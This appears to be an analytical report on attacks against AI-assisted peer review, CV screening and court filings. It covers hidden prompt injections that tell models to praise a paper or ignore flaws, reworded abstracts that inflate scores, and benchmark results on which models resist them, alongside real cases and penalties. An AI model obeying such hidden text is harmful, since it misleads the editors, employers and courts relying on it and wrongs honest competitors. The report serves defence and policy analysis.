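Recent studies don't always test recent models. *Beyond Imitation*, the October 2026 benchmark for AI-assisted reviewing, tested hidden text on four review systems. MLR, which the benchmark's developers built, ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. The other three ran on versions of OpenAI's GPT. The researchers inserted the text after the conclusions of 50 rejected papers, most of them submitted to ICLR 2025, as Ye and colleagues had done in 2024. GPT-4.1 then predicted a score from each review, because one of the systems doesn't give scores.

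| Review system | Predicted score, original | Predicted score, hidden text | System's own score, original | System's own score, hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLR | 7.30 | 8.00 | 6.44 | 6.70 |
| LLM-Review | 6.88 | 9.30 | – | – |
| AI Reviewer | 7.16 | 7.88 | 6.68 | 8.00 |
| AgentReview | 5.51 | 7.19 | 5.68 | 6.11 |

The hidden text strongly influenced all four systems. MLR flagged it in eight of the 50 papers, in most cases as a serious ethical violation and in the rest as an accident that the authors should fix.

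MLR's small average gain probably combines two very different outcomes. If the eight flagged papers had all dropped to a predicted score of 2, for example, the other 42 would have needed to average 9.1 for the overall average to reach 8.0. An author would then have had about a one-in-six chance of being flagged, and would otherwise have received a much better review.

The researchers partly credit MLR's design, which makes the model study the paper before writing. They also point out that MLR received each PDF as images as well as text, and the images didn't contain the hidden text. A venue could provide both formats without waiting for a better model.

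Few experiments have used models from 2026. The table lists the newest models in each kind of test.

| Attack | Newest models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden command in a paper | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash | Still worked on some models, with sharp differences between model families |
| Reworded abstract | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Abstracts optimised on smaller models still raised scores, though generally less often |
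| Invented results | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 (none from 2026) | Accepted up to 67% of fabricated papers at the stricter threshold |
| Vulnerability hidden in code | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6-Sol | Caught 85% to 91% of attacks |

None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These models may resist hidden instructions better than older ones. But The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that hidden text exposed hundreds of ICML 2026 reviewers who used chatbots, so those chatbots still followed it.

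The tests of reworded abstracts may also understate what current models can do. Li and colleagues ran every model at a low reasoning setting and gave it the main text without appendices. A venue that paid for more reasoning might get a reviewer that is harder to sway, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

AI reviewers have improved much more at catching concealed flaws when the errors are artificial than when they are real. *Beyond Imitation* inserted 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 papers, one per copy. MLR caught more than 70% of those that affected a main claim, about four times as many as the next best system. Part of this improvement came from the model, because replacing GPT with Claude in the simplest system also improved its results considerably.

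They then tried papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv after finding an error. MLR, the best system, raised a similar problem in only 26% of them, and the others in 5% to 18%, although none of the authors had been trying to fool the systems. Most of these papers were in mathematics and physics, while the systems were built for machine learning, and some withdrawal notices were too vague to match with the problems the systems raised.

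### Why resistance to hidden text doesn't carry over to rewording

Training a model to ignore instructions in a document doesn't protect it against a reworded abstract, which contains no instructions. The model has to consider the abstract to review the paper, so an author can still influence the review through the abstract's wording.

Results for GPT-5-mini suggest that a model can resist hidden manipulation without resisting visible rewording. None of the 15 hidden strategies that Sahoo and colleagues tried raised its acceptance rate, and GPT-5 resisted them too. But Yang and colleagues raised GPT-5-mini's average score by 0.91 points with visible rewording. The studies used different papers, reviewing prompts and measures of success, so a proper comparison would need to test both attacks on the same papers.

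A more capable reviewer might resist rewording by checking each claim in the abstract against the results and ignoring the framing. A test with hidden instructions wouldn't measure this gain in scientific judgement.

Vulnerability to rewording also depends on whether a person or an AI wrote the paper. Li and colleagues found that restating an abstract, or rewriting it from a summary, worked much more often on human-written papers than on AI-written ones. But among papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected, exaggerated claims worked more often on the AI-written ones. Some groups were small, and one had only about 12 samples. Li and colleagues suggest that AI-written papers may already be close to the style that AI reviewers prefer. If so, rewording may help an author less as more competitors write with AI, but an author who writes without AI would be at a disadvantage.

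### What a human decision can correct

In the AAAI-26 pilot, people made the decisions and could compare the AI review, which gave no score, with human reviews. Baumann and colleagues report that participants surveyed afterward preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, such as finding technical errors and raising new points. Participants also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and make technical errors. They saw AI and human reviews as "complementary rather than interchangeable".

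This division of labour is sensible for honest papers, but it could help an author who has hidden a technical flaw. If committee members rely on the AI review to find technical errors and it reports none, they may take that as evidence that the paper has none. Li and colleagues note that AAAI also used a model to summarise reviewers' discussions for senior committee members. An inflated AI review could therefore influence a decision both directly and through the summary.

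Li and colleagues predict that inflated reviews could bias area chairs and turn some rejections into acceptances. Their June 2026 paper describes no experiment in which area chairs, human or model-simulated, made recommendations from the inflated reviews.

They do offer an argument for it, which is that rewording makes an AI reviewer's ratings more consistent as well as higher. They had the AI reviewer rate each version of a paper eight times and turned the spread of the ratings into a consistency mark from 1 to 4:

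consistency = 1 + 3 × (1 − H / log 8), where H = −(the sum of p log p).

Here p is the share of the eight ratings with a given value, and the sum runs over the values that occur. If all eight ratings agree, H is zero and the mark is 4. In their illustration, the ratings of a paper change from 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 4, 4, 3 to 5, 5, 5, 6, 5, 5, 5, 5. The average rises from 3.9 to 5.1, and the consistency mark from about 2.7 to 3.5. Li and colleagues expect a chair to trust the second set more and to dismiss the first as noise.

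But a chair who receives one AI review can't see this spread, so the argument applies only where a venue runs the model several times. The increase in consistency may also come partly from selection. Li and colleagues measured it only for successful attacks, meaning those that produced a statistically significant rise in ratings. Tightly clustered ratings pass that test more easily.

Other evidence shows that people act on what AI reviewers write. Baumann and colleagues report that in a trial at ICLR 2025 covering more than 20,000 reviews, 27% of the reviewers who received AI feedback on their reviews updated them. Li and colleagues also cite *The AI Review Lottery* by Russo and colleagues (2025), which links AI-assisted reviews to higher scores and acceptance rates. Both studies concern ordinary use of AI, with no attempt to manipulate it, so they don't show how much a manipulated review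 would sway people.

At ICLR 2026, decisions matched human scores better than AI scores. Baumann and colleagues examined the papers that had at least one human review and one AI review. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time, and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time (counting ties as half). Guessing would give 50%. This suggests that chairs did not simply follow the AI scores, but it can't show how much the AI scores influenced them. An AI score may predict acceptance because it swayed the chair or because it reflected merits that the chair saw independently.

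The protection also depends on how many reviews contain a human judgement. Suppose a chair averages three scores, and rewording a paper raises any AI reviewer's score by 1.2 points. If one of the three scores comes from a model, the average rises by 0.4. If a second reviewer has privately adopted a chatbot's score, the average rises by 0.8, and the chair may not know that only one score reflects a human opinion.

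Undeserved praise is easier to correct than a missing criticism. An area chair who doubts a review's praise can check it against the paper, but to notice a missing criticism he would have to find the flaw himself or hear of it from a reviewer who had read the paper without relying on AI. Area chairs also differ in how they work, according to interviews in *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026). A chair who reads the papers closely offers much more protection than one who mostly weighs up the reviews.

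### When several AI reviewers help

A venue could also ask several AI reviewers instead of one and average their scores. This works well when their errors are independent. If each of k reviewers has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × [(1 − ρ)/k + ρ].

If the reviewers' errors are independent (ρ = 0), ten reviewers reduce the variance to 0.1σ². If ρ = 0.5, they reduce it only to 0.55σ², and adding more reviewers cannot bring it below 0.5σ².

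AI reviewers seem to share many errors. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. These correlations are between scores, not errors, so some of the agreement among the models could come from correctly recognising the same good papers. But if that were the main reason, AI scores should agree better with human scores, even allowing for the noise in human reviews.

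The comments were repetitive too. The Claude reviewer used one phrase, a question about how the method handles something, in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers. The most common phrases in the conference's actual reviews each appeared for fewer than 1% of papers.

Manipulation makes averaging riskier, because averaging doesn't remove the effect of an attack that works on every reviewer. Suppose again that scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 6 and a paper's average score is 5.5. Rewording the paper raises its score by 0.7 points with any model it works on. The table compares a single review with an average of nine reviews with independent random variation.

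| Reviews | Chance of passing, original | Chance of passing, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| One review, and the attack works | 31% | 58% |
| Nine reviews, and the attack works on all nine | 7% | 73% |
| Nine reviews, and the attack works on three | 7% | 21% |

When nine reviews are averaged, the original paper rarely passes by luck. If the attack works on all nine, averaging also makes the reworded version much less likely to fail through bad luck. If the attack works on only three, the other six reduce its effect on the average score.

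A venue therefore gains more from using different models than from running one model repeatedly. Because attacks often transfer partly between models, the real benefit probably lies between the last two rows. Taking the median score from three different models would help further, since an attack that works on only one can't raise the median above the higher of the other two scores. A large disagreement between models could also prompt a human check.

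Using several reviewers can help more with finding flaws than with scoring, because only one of them has to notice the problem. If each of three reviewers independently has a 26% chance of finding a flaw, there is a 59% chance that at least one will find it. If they all miss the same flaws, the chance stays at 26%. More reviewers also raise more false alarms, which someone has to check.

### Why penalties reach hidden text more easily than rewording

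Li and colleagues report that ICML's penalties for prompt injection can extend beyond the paper with the hidden instructions to all of an author's submissions and those of their co-authors. CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, treats prompt injection as collusion and a breach of ethics. Guidelines in South Korea also ban hidden prompts, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

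Publishers can also punish authors after a paper is published. In November 2026, Taylor & Francis retracted an article by five academics at Northeast Forestry University in China from *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. Readers had found hidden text in its data availability statement telling a model to write a positive review and leave out anything negative. After the discovery spread on LinkedIn, the publisher investigated, and the authors admitted that they had added the prompt to the revised manuscript (Times Higher Education, *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*).

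Authors normally revise a paper after the first reviews, so the prompt could influence the next round. It also got through editing and production. Lin had found no such prompts in published, peer-reviewed papers when he searched in 2025, but this case shows that they can reach the published literature.

Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, a researcher at Linnaeus University in Sweden who investigates problems in published work, found another case by searching Google Scholar for typical injection phrases. The authors had placed the text inside a figure in a preprint, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. The journal's version of the figure doesn't contain it. Without the file that reviewers received, an outsider can't tell whether the authors removed the text before or after peer review.

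Both discoveries show why hidden text is relatively easy to punish. It stays in every copy of the file, so anyone can find it years later, and the wording usually leaves little doubt about its purpose. An author who weighs the risk might compare

Δp × G with q × L,

where Δp is how much the attack raises his chance of acceptance, G is what acceptance is worth to him, q is the chance that someone catches him, and L is what he would then lose. Suppose the attack adds 20 percentage points and the penalty costs him as much as five acceptances are worth. He would do better not to cheat if the chance of discovery is above 4%.

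Most venues have no rule against rewording, so L is zero there and no detection rate will deter authors from doing it.

A new rule wouldn't solve the problem, because a venue would struggle to prove that an author had broken it. The venue would need both the original version x and the edited version x′, and it receives only x′. An earlier preprint might supply x, but honest authors also revise their preprints and could arrive at exactly the same sentence as a manipulative author.

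The rules already forbid inventing results, and the penalties can end a career, but an investigator usually needs the raw data or a confession to prove that someone did it.

Nobody knows how well the bans on hidden text deter authors. In their survey of the arms race, Wang and colleagues warn that adopting a policy isn't evidence of deterrence, and they find little direct evidence of how people adapt to one. If journals find fewer hidden prompts in future, authors may have stopped manipulating AI reviewers, or they may have switched to rewording.

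### Hiring, where the filter may act unseen

Someone who hides instructions in a CV faces fewer checks than the author of a paper. When an employer uses AI to choose which applicants a recruiter will see, the AI's decision is final for everyone it leaves out. A rejected author gets reviews to read and dispute, whereas a rejected applicant may get no reasons and may not even know that a model was involved.

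A 2026 study found hidden instructions in about 1% of 196,682 CVs. The study counted attempts, not successes, but even a small share can matter because applicants are ranked against each other. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, ten of them hide instructions, and the employer interviews the ten with the highest scores. If every hidden instruction worked, those ten would take every interview. If the employer interviewed 100 people instead, they would take at most a tenth of the interviews.

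A recruiter who reads the CVs shortlisted by an AI may still reject a weak candidate who manipulated it. But the recruiter can't restore the honest applicants who lost their places, because their CVs never reach him. Human decisions therefore offer less protection when people see only the documents the AI has passed than when they read every document alongside it. An employer could reduce the damage by having someone read a random sample of the rejected CVs.

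Penalties are also weaker in hiring than in research. An employer that finds hidden text can reject the applicant, but the applicant can send the same file to another employer, which has no reason to know what the first one found. A researcher who gets caught has a retraction or a misconduct finding attached to his name.

### Court filings, where an opponent reads the document

In court, an opponent has access to the document and a reason to look for problems in it. In Connecticut's *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* (AAN-CV-25-6066141-S), a plaintiff hid instructions to AI models in a motion and later called them an audit. On 6 August 2026, the judge revoked his right to file electronically, so he must now file on paper, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*.

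People, rather than software, caught the plaintiff. Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* credits a court worker who noticed odd spacing, while Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* says that the judge spotted the passage on a printout. The judge then ordered the plaintiff to explain himself, but the threat of a sanction evidently didn't deter him. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) recounts that he hid more text in his next filings, including a greeting and a link to a video, and said that these were jokes.

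Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review or decide filings, and the judge had denied the motion after reading it on paper. He punished the attempt itself, which makes enforcement much easier because nobody has to show that a model read the text or that the text changed the outcome. A venue that bans hidden instructions can do the same.

Hidden text is a risk even when there is no official AI reviewer. National Law Review's *You Can Use AI in Court. You Can’t Secretly Rig It* notes that the judge in a hidden-text case acknowledged using AI tools to help prepare his decision, although he checked the work himself. He also said that the opposing party and its lawyers might use AI, so hidden text could mislead them too. Similarly, when peer reviewers use chatbots privately, an author doesn't know who will give the paper to a model.

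The only evidence of how the text would have affected a model is anecdotal. The news site 404 Media gave ChatGPT the motion and asked for a ruling, and ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff. When asked about hidden instructions, it replied that it had noticed and ignored them, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*. But a model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, and ChatGPT might have ruled the same way without the hidden text.

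A Brazilian case from May 2026 did involve a court with its own AI system. Two lawyers hid text in their filing that told the system to treat it lightly and not to challenge the attached documents. Mondaq reports that a screening step flagged the text before the model processed the filing. The court fined the lawyers 10% of the amount in dispute, about US$16,000, and referred them to the bar.

Lawyers openly write to persuade, and courts don't need to punish this because the other side can point out what a filing exaggerates or leaves out. Hidden text is dangerous because the other side can't see it and so can't reply. In peer review, only the reviewer has the job of challenging the author's framing, and the reviewer may be the model the author tailored the paper to.
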